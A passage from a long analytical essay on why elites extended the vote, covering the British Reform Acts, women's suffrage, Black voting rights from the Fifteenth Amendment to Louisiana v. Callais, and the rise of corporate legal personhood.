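Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, education, war, inequality and many other factors. They calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the result. A more basic problem is that news of a revolution spreads ideas as well as fear. In 1848 a reformer in Copenhagen or The Hague could point to Paris both as a warning and as an example of what a free people ought to have. The study includes a measure of the spread of Enlightenment ideas, but any such measure is unlikely to capture what people read in the newspapers that spring.

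Przeworski reached a similar conclusion from worldwide data in *Conquered or Granted?*. He asked whether poor men had conquered the vote or been granted it by their rulers. He found that demonstrations, riots and strikes were strongly correlated with reform, and concluded that "conquered" was the better description where voting had been restricted by class. But Aidt and Jensen point out that his data on unrest begin only after the First World War, when many European men already had the vote. In another study, they found that a correlation between strikes and reform in twelve western European countries no longer held once they allowed for fixed differences between countries and for shocks that affected all of them at once.

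Sweden helps to separate the threat of revolution from a rival explanation, that governments gave men the vote in return for fighting. Military service fits Britain's reform of 1918 well, because Parliament could hardly deny the vote to conscripts returning from the trenches, but it cannot explain Sweden's reform later that year, because Sweden stayed out of the war. Swedish Conservatives had conceded votes for all men in elections to one chamber in 1909, while keeping control of the other through rules that favoured taxpayers. They rejected a further reform in 1917 but gave way in late 1918, after monarchies had fallen in Russia and Germany and workers at home were demonstrating in such numbers that the upper classes feared a revolution. The war contributed to Sweden's reform only by bringing down other governments and damaging the economy.

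### Party advantage and cleaner streets

The Reform Act of 1867 best supports another rival explanation, competition between parties. In 1866 Lord Russell's Liberal government proposed a moderate extension of the vote. Conservatives and rebel Liberals defeated it as too generous, and the government fell. A year later the Conservatives, led in the Commons by Benjamin Disraeli, passed a more radical measure themselves. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb argued that Disraeli hoped the new voters would be grateful.

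Acemoglu and Robinson reply that if this was the plan, it failed, because the Conservatives lost the election of 1868. That is a weak reply, because Treisman found that rulers often misjudge how reform will affect them. It is weaker still if the Act didn't cause the defeat. Berlinski and Dewan, as summarised by Aidt and Franck, compared constituencies where the electorate had grown by different amounts and found that the reform did not cause the Liberals' later rise.

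Acemoglu and Robinson make a better argument, based on the details of the Act. Conservative support was concentrated in the counties, where landlords could watch how their tenants voted, but the Act increased the number of voters there by 45 percent, compared with 145 percent in the towns. A party that only wanted votes would hardly have designed it this way. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw some reform as unavoidable and each wanted to write it. Disraeli's real success was to limit the number of seats that moved from the countryside to the towns.

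It is much less certain that a threat of *revolution* made the 1867 reform unavoidable. In July 1866 the government closed Hyde Park to a reform demonstration, and the crowd pulled down the railings. This alarmed respectable London, but it was far less serious than the 1848 revolution in Paris. Turner and Zhan, in another study that Aidt and Franck cite, found that share prices fell in response to the bill. If investors had thought the bill would save them from a revolution, prices should have risen. But prices could also have fallen because investors learned from the bill how worried the government was. Still, the threat of revolution explains the 1832 reform better than the 1867 one.

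The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) proposed that some of the elite themselves wanted a wider vote. As Acemoglu summarises it, a larger electorate can reduce clientelism, the exchange of favours for votes, which costs the elite money. An invented example shows why candidates offer such favours. A town has 200 voters and £1,000 to spend, and a sewer would cost the full £1,000 and be worth £7 to each voter. A candidate who promises the sewer will lose to one who promises £9.90 each to 101 voters and nothing to the rest. Voters would be better off on average with the sewer, since £1,000 shared among all 200 is only £5 each, but no candidate can win by offering it.

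If the town doubles its electorate to 400, a candidate has to buy 201 votes and can pay less than £5 for each. A candidate who promises the sewer now beats one who buys votes, so the original voters are better off even though their voting power has halved.

This explanation fits some of what followed in Britain, where Parliament reformed town government in 1835, and it shows why a well-off merchant in a filthy city might support reform without fearing anyone. It explains less well why reform was so hard to pass. If most of the elite stood to gain, reform should have done better than a majority of one in the Commons and a defeat in the Lords. It also doesn't explain why so many reforms came just after unrest. It probably describes a minority of reformers, who became more important once other people were frightened.

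### From Putney to the Charter

The argument for giving poor men the vote was far older than these Acts. In 1647, after Parliament's army had defeated King Charles I, officers and soldiers met at Putney, near London, to debate a new constitution. Colonel Thomas Rainsborough argued that even the poorest man in England was not bound to obey a government he had no say in choosing. General Henry Ireton answered that the vote belonged to people with a "permanent fixed interest" in the country, meaning land or trade. He added that if a natural right gave every man a vote, it would also let him take his neighbour's goods.

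Both sides were still using these arguments in the 1860s, so the arguments alone can't explain why Parliament acted when it did. Acemoglu and Robinson make the same point about Europe as a whole. Educated people everywhere could read Rousseau and Thomas Paine by the early nineteenth century, but the elites of Germany and Sweden resisted for about another hundred years.

Chartism, the largest British movement for the vote, failed despite having an argument and strong popular pressure behind it. The People's Charter of 1838 demanded votes for all men, a secret ballot and four other reforms. Its supporters petitioned Parliament in 1839, 1842 and 1848, the second time with more than three million signatures, and Parliament refused every time. There was also an armed rising in Wales in 1839 and mass strikes in 1842. The middle class had the vote by then and mostly sided with the government, much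 as the writer in the *Poor Man's Guardian* had feared. In the 1850s Russell tried to extend the vote to better-off workers to stop the movement from reviving, but the Commons saw no need for it once the protests had ended.

The Chartists reasoned much like the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. One of their best-known speakers, the preacher Joseph Rayner Stephens, called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question", meaning that working people needed the vote to eat. But hungry people don't always ask for the vote. The Swing rioters wanted better wages, and some farmers raised them. It took decades of pamphlets and meetings to persuade workers that their poverty had a political cause and that the vote was the remedy. The model assumes that the poor already believe this. If they didn't, a frightened elite could offer them a smaller concession than the vote.

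Debate also weakened the old case for excluding poor men, which was that they depended on others and would vote as they were told. Some of the radicals at Putney had been willing to exclude servants and beggars for this reason, and John Adams later used it to defend excluding men without property. A secret ballot would largely have solved the problem, because employers could not have punished workers for votes they couldn't see. But Parliament didn't introduce one until 1872, five years after it gave the vote to most male householders in the towns. So by 1867 most members of Parliament either no longer believed that workers were too dependent to vote or no longer cared.

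### What decided the British reforms

| Test | 1832 | 1867 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Riots from August 1830, and a reforming government from November | A slump, the Hyde Park riots and a change of government in 1866 |
| Cost | Whigs expected the new voters to support them | Conservatives expected risks and tried to limit them |
| Pressure | Strong, but partly from people who gained nothing | Real, though probably short of revolutionary |
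| Selectivity | Left out nearly all workers | Left out most farm labourers |
| Durability | Never reversed | Never reversed |

The timing is weaker evidence that the threat of revolution drove reform once we count the unrest that didn't lead to it. Machine-breakers rioted from 1811 to 1816, and in 1819 cavalry charged a huge reform meeting at Peterloo in Manchester, but no reform followed either. In 1830, by contrast, the riots came just as the Whigs, who wanted reform, were taking office. Probably neither the riots nor the Whigs' convictions would have been enough alone.

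The strongest evidence against principle as the cause of reform is that Parliament extended the vote selectively. Rainsborough's argument applied to every man bound by the law, but Parliament gave the vote to £10 householders in 1832 and mostly to townsmen in 1867. Farm labourers waited until 1884, and women, to whom the same argument applied, waited longer. No theory of consent makes a man's right to vote depend on whether he rents in Leeds or in a village outside it. The parties' interests explain these distinctions much better.

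We can learn little about the vote from the durability test, because voters can defend the vote once they have it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model relies on this, since the vote could not reassure the poor if the rich could take it back. Sometimes the rich could, as in France. A revolution won the vote for all Frenchmen in 1848, and two years later the legislature took it away from 2.8 million of them. The army had crushed a rising of Parisian workers in June 1848, so by 1850 the workers could no longer mount the kind of revolution that had won them the vote.

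## Votes for women and for Black Americans

New Jersey's constitution of 1776 gave the vote to "all inhabitants" worth £50, and a state law of 1797 referred to a voter as "he or she". Some widows, single women and free Black people met the requirement and voted. Few wives qualified, because under coverture their movable goods belonged to their husbands. In 1807 the legislature limited the vote to white men who paid taxes. It could not amend the constitution by ordinary statute, so it claimed to be settling doubts about what the constitution meant. The words "all inhabitants" stayed in the constitution until the state replaced it in 1844.

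The same law in effect dropped the £50 requirement for white men. Other states also opened voting to poorer white men while excluding other groups. According to *Bringing Politics Back In*, three of the 13 states barred people of colour from voting in 1790, and 20 of 26 did so in 1840, by which time most had stopped requiring white men to own property. *Redefining the Nation* suggests why extending rights to poor white men didn't lead to rights for everyone else. Politicians change the franchise to gain an advantage, but within shared ideas about who belongs to the political community. In New Jersey the ruling Republicans suspected that women favoured their Federalist rivals, and the idea that voters should be white men gave them a respectable justification for excluding women.

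### What husbands gained from wives' property rights

American and British wives gained control of property decades before they gained the vote. Maine let married women own separate property in 1844 and New York in 1848, and Parliament passed similar Acts for England from 1870. The legislators and their voters were all men. Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, asked what men gained by granting wives these rights.

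In their model, a man would like his own wife to have no rights, since any power she gains reduces his. But he has reasons to want other men's wives to have some. He would like his daughters to be able to stand up to their husbands. The model also assumes that mothers care more than fathers do about their children's welfare, so wives with more say will spend more of their families' money on schooling, and his children will then find better-educated people to marry.

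A man can't exempt his own wife from a law that gives women more rights, so he has to weigh the control he would lose at home against the benefit to his children and grandchildren. Suppose he values that control at 10. In a farming economy where schooling adds little to earnings, the benefit might be worth 4 to him, and he votes against the law. If new industries pay well for educated workers, the benefit might rise to 13, and he votes for it. Doepke and Tertilt conclude that technological change brought about the reforms by making education more valuable.

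Some of the evidence for the model is good. The reforms came as families were having fewer children and educating them more. Geddes and Lueck, whose study Doepke and Tertilt cite, found that the first American states to act were richer and more urban and had more girls in school. Only 5 percent of married American women were in the labour force even in 1920, and another study found that more women worked in the states without these laws. Both findings count against the rival explanation that men wanted their wives' wages. The model also explains why some women could vote in school elections early, in Kentucky from 1838 and in England from 1870, although political rights usually came last.

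Doepke and Tertilt also show that legislators and newspapers gradually shifted from discussing husbands' rights to discussing children's needs. This is weaker evidence, because people who had become convinced that the old law was unjust might well have talked the same way. Wealthy English fathers could already protect a daughter's property through a trust, so the men with the most influence in Parliament had less to gain than the model implies. Several of the early American laws followed the financial panic of 1837 and protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, which also benefited men, but much more immediately than having educated grandchildren would.

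### Why fear of revolution doesn't explain women's votes

The threat-of-revolution model explains women's suffrage poorly. *Men, Women, and the Ballot* (Braun and Kvasnicka 2010) argues that women did not win the vote anywhere by force or the threat of force, and notes that Acemoglu and Robinson themselves accept that revolution played no role when British women got the vote in 1918. Militant British suffragettes had smashed windows and set fire to empty buildings. These attacks could embarrass the government, but nobody thought the suffragettes could overthrow it, and they stopped the attacks when war broke out in 1914.

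*Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski's study of worldwide data, also concludes that electoral calculation best explains why women got the vote, rather than revolutionary threat. Working men had won the vote by fighting for it, and the parties that then organised them wanted more voters than their rivals had. If this is right, votes for poor men helped women by creating competition between parties, not by setting a precedent that men felt bound to follow.

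Teele explains how this competition operates. She sorts 177 countries by how women got the vote. In 28 percent, a colonial power or a conqueror imposed it. In 15 percent, men and women got the vote together, and another 14 percent had mixed histories, often involving a return to democracy after a dictatorship. Her explanation covers the remaining 44 percent, where some men were already voting and had to decide whether to let women in.

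Suppose 1,000 men vote, and a governing party expects 480 of them to support it and 520 to support its rival. If 1,000 women also voted and 550 of them backed the government, it would win by 1,030 to 970. If the party has misjudged the women, it loses an election it was going to lose anyway. A government that expects 600 of the men's votes has no reason to take that gamble. So reform requires a party that is in danger of losing but still strong enough to change the law. The party also needs some way of knowing how women will vote. A suffrage movement provides that, and its organisation can bring women to the polls.

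Politicians' electoral interests explain some things that a change in public morality would not. Quebec's Liberals resisted women's suffrage, then supported it in the next legislative session, when they hoped women would help them win. In 32 countries that Teele examined, leaders of the left, centre and right were about equally likely to be in office when women got the vote. Conservatives in Chile counted on support from devout Catholic women. When Norway first let women vote in national elections, in 1907, it admitted only those with property, a restriction that is easier to explain by what conservatives wanted than by any theory of what qualifies a person to vote.

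Teele's theory assumes that politicians treated women as a source of votes like any other, but many didn't. Castillo argues in *Motivation Alignment, Historical Cleavages, and Women's Suffrage in Latin America* that leaders there also considered how women's votes would affect relations between the sexes. In her account, reform before the Second World War required both an electoral reason and a belief that the social order would survive. Her argument seems worth testing against Teele's own cases, since a party that thought women's voting would ruin family life might reasonably prefer to lose an election.

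### The American West

By 1915, no state east of the Mississippi had given women full voting rights (Ulrich, *Woman Suffrage West to East*, 2020). New York's legislature rejected every appeal from 1876 to 1913, although the state was home to the movement's best-known leaders. Wyoming Territory had given women the vote in 1869 through a bill that Helton, in *Woman Suffrage in the West*, credits to legislator William Bright.

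Braun and Kvasnicka think the West gave women the vote early mainly because it had few women. In the 1870 census, the West had 330 men aged 15 to 49 for every 100 women, compared with 95 in the Northeast. Women would therefore have made up about 23 percent of western voters and 51 percent of northeastern ones, so western men gave up much less power by letting women vote. The scarcity of women predicted early reform better than anything else in the study, even after allowing for differences in population and economy.

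Teele's *How the West Was Won* offers a different explanation. It examines decisions by legislatures in 45 states between 1893 and 1920. Close party competition and a strong suffrage movement predicted support for reform, and Teele finds that the West had both. But Braun and Kvasnicka say the movement was much less organised in the West than in other regions, and they quote another economist on the "remarkably poor correspondence" between its strength and its victories.

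The disagreement is partly about dates. Teele's data begin in 1893, after Wyoming and Utah had first given women the vote, so they can't explain the earliest reforms. A shortage of women explains why men had little to lose from reform, but not why they would pursue it. Early on, a territory might have wanted to attract female settlers or publicity. Later, when parties were evenly matched, even a small group of new voters could decide an election. The two explanations are more compatible than their proponents suggest. *Votes for Women*, an economists' review of the American evidence, also finds that no single theory is enough.

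Utah let women vote in 1870 even though it had no great shortage of them, so it doesn't fit well with the theory that a scarcity of women led to suffrage. Some members of Congress had hoped that Mormon women would use their votes against polygamy. They didn't, and in 1887 Congress took the vote away from Utah's women. They got it back when the territory became a state in 1896.

### The First World War

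Many countries gave women the vote between 1917 and 1920, including Sweden and the Netherlands, which had been neutral in the First World War. France and Italy, where women had worked just as hard during the war, did not do so until the end of the Second World War. These differences are hard to explain if the vote was a reward for war work, as politicians often called it. A study that Teele cites found that the statistical link between war and women's suffrage comes mainly from European countries and the Second World War.

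Britain's 1918 Act gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property condition or were married to a man who did. It therefore left out many of the young, single women who had filled shells in the munitions factories, which weakens the claim that women were given the vote for their war work. Teele points out that conservatives could more easily accept older and richer women as voters.

In the United States, President Woodrow Wilson told the Senate on 30 September 1918 that women's suffrage was vital to winning the war. The next day, the constitutional amendment fell two votes short in the Senate. The Senate passed it in June 1919, after the war had ended and an election had changed some of its members. By then women could already vote in New York and several other large states, so senators seeking re-election there had to consider them. The war probably gave some politicians an honourable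 way to change sides, but it doesn't seem to have been their reason for doing so.

### Swiss men vote twice

Swiss women could get the national vote only if a majority of male voters agreed. In February 1959, 67 percent of the men who voted rejected the change, but in February 1971, 66 percent approved it. Nobody was threatening revolt in either year, and Switzerland fought no war in between.

Teele's theory explains the Swiss delay fairly well. From 1959 the same four parties shared the seven seats in the government in fixed proportions, so no party had much to gain from finding new voters. She also partly blames the caution of Swiss suffragists. But the theory is about politicians, and ordinary men made the decision in 1971. They had no seats to win, and giving women the vote would roughly halve the weight of each man's own vote.

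After 1959 several Swiss cantons, beginning with Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva, let women vote in local affairs, and men elsewhere could see that this had not destroyed families. In the late 1960s the government proposed to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception for Switzerland's treatment of women. The exception made it embarrassingly clear how unusual the country had become, and suffragists marched on Bern in protest in 1969. The main parties, divided in 1959, now supported reform.

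As in the British campaign against the slave trade, concern for the nation's reputation was partly self-interest and partly belief. But new voters coming of age over twelve years can't account for so large a swing, so many men must have changed their minds. Of all the cases so far, only the admission of the Jews in revolutionary France comes as close to showing that argument can work without force. The Swiss case also shows how slowly argument can work. Swiss men had all had the vote since 1848, and men in the half-canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept women out of its local elections until a court overruled them in 1990.

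### The five tests for women

The timing of women's suffrage usually depended on elections and party alliances. The arguments for it were already decades old, and Condorcet had published the essential one in 1790. Politicians mostly expected to gain from extending the vote, but male voters in Switzerland accepted a loss of influence for no obvious return.

Women had little power to punish legislators who refused them the vote, at least until some women could vote. *The Woman Suffrage Movement in the United States* still rejects calling the vote a gift, because it took skilful organisation to get any legislature to act. The strongest evidence against explaining the vote by principle is that it was extended selectively. Norway and Britain first gave it to women whom conservatives trusted, and the American amendment of 1920 did very little for Black women in the South, whom state rules kept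 from voting until 1965.

Women have kept the vote almost everywhere, but this is weak evidence that people believed they should have it, just as it was for men. Women lost the vote in New Jersey and Utah when they were few among the voters or had no say in the legislature that made the decision.

### The Fifteenth Amendment

Black American men gained constitutional protection for their vote in 1870, half a century before women did. The Fifteenth Amendment barred the states and the federal government from denying the vote "on account of race, color, or previous condition of servitude".

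The Republicans who passed the Fifteenth Amendment stood to gain from it. Congress had already required the defeated southern states to let Black men vote, and in 1868 these men had helped the Republican Ulysses Grant win the presidency. A constitutional amendment would protect those votes and add more in the North, where many elections were close. But it was also a risk, because white voters in several northern states, including Ohio in 1867, had recently refused to let Black men vote. The party's 1868 platform had left the question in the North to the states, and Republicans proposed the amendment only after the election.

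Many of them also believed in it. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) quotes the Union general William Sherman: "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot". This argument appeals to fairness, though it covers only people who fought. A party that wanted only votes would probably have protected Black votes just in the South, where it had most to gain and where white northerners objected least.

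Congress considered a broader version of the Fifteenth Amendment that would also have banned property and education tests, but dropped it. Massachusetts and Connecticut used literacy tests that kept Irish immigrants from voting, and westerners wanted to keep excluding the Chinese. In Hohfeld's terms, the amendment gave Black men an immunity against laws that denied them the vote because of race, but it didn't give anyone a claim to vote. A state could still turn a Black man away for being poor or illiterate, as long as it didn't give his race as the reason.

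### How the South ended Black voting

After federal troops stopped protecting Republican governments in the South in 1877, violence and fraud reduced the Black vote. Beginning with Mississippi in 1890, southern states rewrote their constitutions to exclude the Black voters who remained. They used poll taxes, literacy tests and examinations of "good character", and relied on white officials to apply them unequally. According to Kagan, the number of Black registered voters in Louisiana fell from 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

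Nobody had repealed the Fifteenth Amendment. New Jersey's legislators had claimed to be interpreting their constitution when they took away women's votes, and the southern states now claimed to be obeying theirs. In both places the principle remained law but did not help the people it covered, because nobody in office would enforce it. *How Suffrage Politics Made—and Makes—America* (2018) describes the amendment as effectively nullified by about 1900.

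Both parties' interests had changed since 1870. Southern Democrats had recently faced alliances of Black Republicans and poor white farmers and wanted to prevent more of them. National Republicans cared less than before about protecting Black voters. In 1890 the House passed a bill to supervise federal elections in the South, but the Senate never passed it. In 1896 Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress with hardly any southern seats, so they no longer needed Black southerners' votes. In 1903 the Supreme Court told Black citizens of Alabama who could no longer vote that it could do little for them and that they should ask the political branches for help.

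Black Americans' right to vote did not outlast the Republican Party's need for votes, although some Republicans went on protesting. This suggests that principle was not the main support for the right. The principle was still useful later, because the Fifteenth Amendment gave Congress the power to act when it finally wanted to.

### The Cold War and civil rights

The legal historian Mary Dudziak argued in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that the federal government began to want civil rights for Black Americans partly because of its reputation abroad. After 1945 the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for allies, many of them newly independent countries in Asia and Africa. American embassies reported that foreign newspapers were full of stories about lynchings and segregated schools, and Soviet broadcasters used these stories against the United States.

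Her best evidence is what officials said to each other and to the courts. In 1952 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools, arguing in its brief that discrimination provided "grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The brief included a letter from the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, about the damage to foreign relations. When the Court ruled against segregation in 1954, the government's Voice of America radio service broadcast the news to eastern Europe within the hour. Three years later President Eisenhower sent troops to protect Black pupils in Little Rock, Arkansas, and told Americans that their enemies were gloating over the crisis.

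Some officials surely used the Cold War to sell a reform they wanted anyway, but the evidence suggests that the government was also concerned with appearances. The diplomatic reports were private, so they were not written to persuade the public. The government also took away the passport of the Black singer Paul Robeson, who criticised American racism abroad. It would have had no reason to silence him if it had wanted only justice for Black Americans.

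Concern for the country's reputation also favours changes that foreigners can see. Dudziak thinks this limited how far reform went, because legal equality was easier to advertise than an end to poverty or to segregated housing. Concern for reputation explains the general direction of federal policy from the late 1940s better than it explains any one law, since the Soviet Union had been broadcasting about American racism for nearly twenty years before Congress passed the Voting Rights Act.

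### The Voting Rights Act of 1965

Congress had passed weaker laws in 1957, 1960 and 1964, which mostly relied on the attorney general to sue. Each time a court banned one method of keeping Black people from voting, local officials switched to another. On 7 March 1965, state troopers in Selma, Alabama, beat people marching for the vote, and national television broadcast the attack. President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a new law eight days later and signed it on 6 August.

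The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests in the places with the worst records of voting discrimination and let the federal government send its own registrars there. Section 5 required those places to get federal approval before changing any voting rule, so officials could no longer replace a rule the courts had struck down with a new discriminatory one. Section 2 banned racial discrimination in voting nationwide and let victims sue.

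The US Commission on Civil Rights reported that registration among Black adults in Mississippi rose from 6.7 percent just before the Voting Rights Act of 1965 to 59.8 percent in 1967. Their wish to vote can't have changed much in two years, so the Act probably caused most of the rise. Justice Kagan cites a similar finding that almost as many Black people registered in six southern states in the five years after the Act as in the hundred years before it.

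| Test | Fifteenth Amendment, 1870 | Voting Rights Act, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the war and the 1868 election | Five months after Selma |
| Cost | Republicans expected Black votes but risked white ones in the North | Democrats expected Black votes but risked white ones in the South |
| Pressure | Limited, and dependent on federal troops | Mass protest, northern Black voters and foreign criticism |
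| Selectivity | Left out women and allowed literacy tests | Strictest in the South, and widened to language minorities in 1975 |
| Durability | Lost in practice in the South by about 1900 | Registration has lasted, but courts have weakened the protections |

President Lyndon Johnson's aide Bill Moyers recalled him saying, after signing the Civil Rights Act in 1964, that the Democrats had just handed the South to the Republicans for a long time. If Moyers remembered correctly, Johnson then went ahead with the Voting Rights Act of 1965 even though it would annoy the same white Southern voters. The new Black voters would make up for some of the loss, but he can't have been confident that they would make up for all of it.

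Pressure also mattered, but unlike the rioters of 1830, the Selma marchers could not have overthrown the government. They made white Americans elsewhere see what was done to keep Black people from voting, which fits Anderson's view that protest makes people listen. Their protest also made the country look bad abroad, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the Cold War.

### From *Shelby County* to *Callais*

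Once Black southerners could vote, some officials looked for ways to make their votes count for less. A city with a white majority could elect its whole council citywide, so that Black candidates always lost. A state could pack Black voters into one district or split them among several. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that people challenging such schemes had to prove a discriminatory purpose. Congress disagreed and in 1982 rewrote Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to cover rules that *result* in members of a racial group having "less opportunity" to elect the representatives they want. It added that no group had a right to seats in proportion to its numbers.

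The Court has since removed much of this protection. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), it struck down the formula used to determine which places needed federal approval because it found that conditions in the South had changed dramatically. Section 5 remained in the statute but no longer applied to anyone through the formula. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg compared this to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you aren't getting wet. Her point also applies to the durability test, since a right's survival while a law protects it is weak evidence that it would survive without the law.

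Louisiana's 2022 map had a Black majority in one of its six congressional districts. A federal judge found that the map probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act by not including a second such district, so the state drew one, which stretched about 250 miles. Other voters then sued, arguing that the state had sorted people by race. On 29 April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court agreed with them six to three and struck down the new map.

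Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion left Section 2 in force but held that a state violates it only when the evidence strongly suggests intentional discrimination. Challengers now have to produce an alternative map that is drawn without using race and meets all the state's legitimate aims, including helping a political party. They must also show that Black and white voters vote differently in ways that party loyalty can't explain.

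These conditions are very hard to meet where most Black voters are Democrats and most white voters are Republicans. Suppose a Republican legislature breaks up a Black-majority district and says it wanted another Republican seat. The restored district would normally elect a Democrat, so the challengers' map would not meet the state's aim. Alito argued that without such a rule, Democrats could present an ordinary party dispute as a racial one, and federal courts don't hear complaints about party advantage. Kagan replied that Congress had already rejected a test of intent in 1982, because intent is nearly impossible to prove. She has the stronger case on what Congress meant to do. Alito answered partly that Congress lacked the power to do it, since the Fifteenth Amendment bans only intentional discrimination.

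The two sides also disagree about what the right to vote includes. Alito held that a minority voter is entitled to the same chance as anybody else under whatever lawful criteria the state uses, "nothing less and nothing more". Kagan believes that citizens lose part of the right itself when the state divides their community so that their votes can never elect anyone. She sees *Callais* as a reversal, while he sees it as correcting a mistake about what the right was. Either way, Black voters lost a legal protection they had been using for forty years. In *Bang, Bang, Bang*, Karlan (2026) describes what remains of Section 2 as little more than a ban on diluting votes on purpose.

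The effects came quickly. A month later, Louisiana approved a map that removed a majority-Black district and was expected to give Republicans another seat (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026). *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) reports that Black Mississippians did not get the special elections for their state's supreme court that an earlier legal victory should have brought them. An election lawyer quoted in *WashU Expert* (Schoenherr, 2026) thought the November 2026 election results might have softened the immediate political impact, but not the long-term damage to minority representation.

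Black Louisianans can still register and vote, which almost none of them could do in 1904. Congress may not be able to restore the wider protection the way it did in 1982, because the Court has now said that the Fifteenth Amendment gives Congress no power to ban voting rules for their unequal effects alone.

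## Corporations as legal persons

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1868, bars states from taking any person's life, liberty or property without due process of law and from denying any person "the equal protection of the laws". Its framers wanted above all to protect former slaves. But *We the Corporations* (Winkler, 2018) reports that from 1868 to 1912 the Supreme Court decided only 28 Fourteenth Amendment cases about the rights of African Americans, and 312 about the rights of corporations. *The Long March of the Corporate Rights Movement*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, puts the total number of Fourteenth Amendment cases in that period at 604, so just over half concerned corporations and less than 5 percent concerned African Americans.

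Hardly anyone thinks a company matters morally for its own sake, so judges must have given companies rights because of some other reasoning or pressure, not because they realised they had been wronging them.

### Three theories of the corporation

Suppose ten people own a bakery and turn it into a corporation. The law then treats the bakery as separate from its owners. It can own an oven and sue a supplier in its own name, and it continues to exist even if all ten owners die. Lawyers have explained what a corporation is in three main ways.

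Under the *grant theory*, also called the concession theory, the state creates the corporation and can decide which powers to give it. Under the *aggregate theory*, a bakery owned by ten people is only those people using one name, and their rights pass through to it. If the state must give the ten people a hearing before seizing their oven, it must do the same for the bakery. Under the *real entity theory*, whose best-known defender was the German jurist Otto von Gierke, an organised group has a will of its own and exists whether or not the state recognises it. Its rights depend on what kind of entity it is and may differ from those of its members.

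| Theory | What the bakery is | Could the state stop it spending money on an election? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Something the state made | Yes, by withholding the power |
| Aggregate | Ten people using one name | Only if it could stop the ten from spending together |
| Real entity | An organisation with its own will | Depends on whether such an organisation should be free to speak |

The American philosopher John Dewey argued in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926) that none of these theories settles which rights a corporation should have, because people had used each of them for opposite purposes. Some lawyers treated trade unions as real entities to make them liable for damages, while others did so to give them more dignity and independence. Opponents of unions described them as mere collections of individuals to make collective bargaining harder, and defenders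 used the same description to protect union funds, since the individual members had nothing worth seizing. Governments had used the grant theory to keep rival organisations weak, but it could also help a company if a legislature gave it a generous charter.

Dewey gave a similar account of the older idea that a corporation is a fiction. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent IV held that a chapter of clergy could not be excommunicated because it had neither a body nor a will. The penalty fell on every member instead. Centuries later, the same idea could help a company escape blame, on the reasoning that something without a soul cannot be guilty.

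Dewey himself proposed that "person" in law should mean only a unit that has rights and duties, much as "dry" has a special meaning when applied to wine. He would decide whether a company should have a particular right by looking at the consequences of granting it. This approach doesn't settle whose gains and losses should count most, and a judge applying a constitution that contains the word "person" can't ignore the word. But Dewey's account of how lawyers use the theories fits the American cases very well.

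### A bank and a college

In 1805 Georgia taxed the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States. The bank refused to pay, and state officials carried off some of its silver. The bank sued in federal court. Federal courts could hear disputes between citizens of different states, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether a bank could count as a citizen. *Don Franzen Talks with Adam Winkler on the Corporate Civil Rights Movement* presents this as the first corporate rights case.

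In *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a corporation was "certainly not a citizen", but that the Court could consider the citizenship of its members. The bank could sue because its members were citizens of Pennsylvania and the tax collector was a citizen of Georgia. This approach, known as the aggregate theory, gave the bank access to federal court without deciding whether Georgia could tax it.

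Under this theory, one shareholder in Georgia would have kept the bank out of federal court, because the Court had already held that in a suit between citizens of different states, nobody on one side could come from the same state as anyone on the other. This became a serious obstacle as companies sold shares more widely, and in 1844 the Court began to treat a corporation as a citizen of the state that had chartered it.

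*Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) relied on the grant theory. New Hampshire had tried to turn the college, which held a royal charter from 1769, into a public university by adding trustees and putting state overseers above them. Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law", with only the properties that its charter gave it. He held that the charter was a contract, and the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. The grant theory therefore protected the college from the state, even though it made corporations wholly dependent on the state. In Hohfeld's terms, the college had an immunity against the legislature.

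Justice Joseph Story pointed out that a state could get around the decision by reserving, when it granted a charter, the right to change it later. Many states did so. They also stopped passing a separate law for each new corporation and let anyone who met standard conditions form one. The historian of economics Nicola Giocoli notes that incorporation then looked less like a legal privilege, so the grant theory seemed less natural than it had in Marshall's day.

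### Conkling's journal and the headnote

California's constitution of 1879 let most property owners, but not railroads, deduct a mortgage from the taxable value of their property. The Southern Pacific Railroad refused to pay the tax and arranged a series of test cases, claiming that the tax denied it equal protection.

Roscoe Conkling argued the first of these cases, against San Mateo County, in the Supreme Court in 1882. He was a former senator who had sat on the congressional committee that drafted the Fourteenth Amendment in 1866. He produced the committee's unpublished journal and told the justices that the drafters had chosen the word "person" instead of "citizen" partly to protect corporations.

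Historians distrust this story mainly because the journal doesn't support it. The legal historian Howard Jay Graham checked Conkling's account against the journal in 1938 and found that Conkling had misrepresented the drafting. Conkling was also working for the railroad and describing events from sixteen years earlier to judges who had no published copy to compare with his. A simpler explanation for the word "person" is that the drafters wanted to protect immigrants and others who were not citizens.

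The story persisted nonetheless. Conkling had told it to help a corporation, but critics of corporations also found it useful. Harkins (2014), in *The Uneasy Relationship of Hobby Lobby, Conestoga Wood, the Affordable Care Act*, describes how historians of the Progressive and New Deal periods came to allege that businessmen and their friends in Congress had secretly written protection for companies into the amendment.

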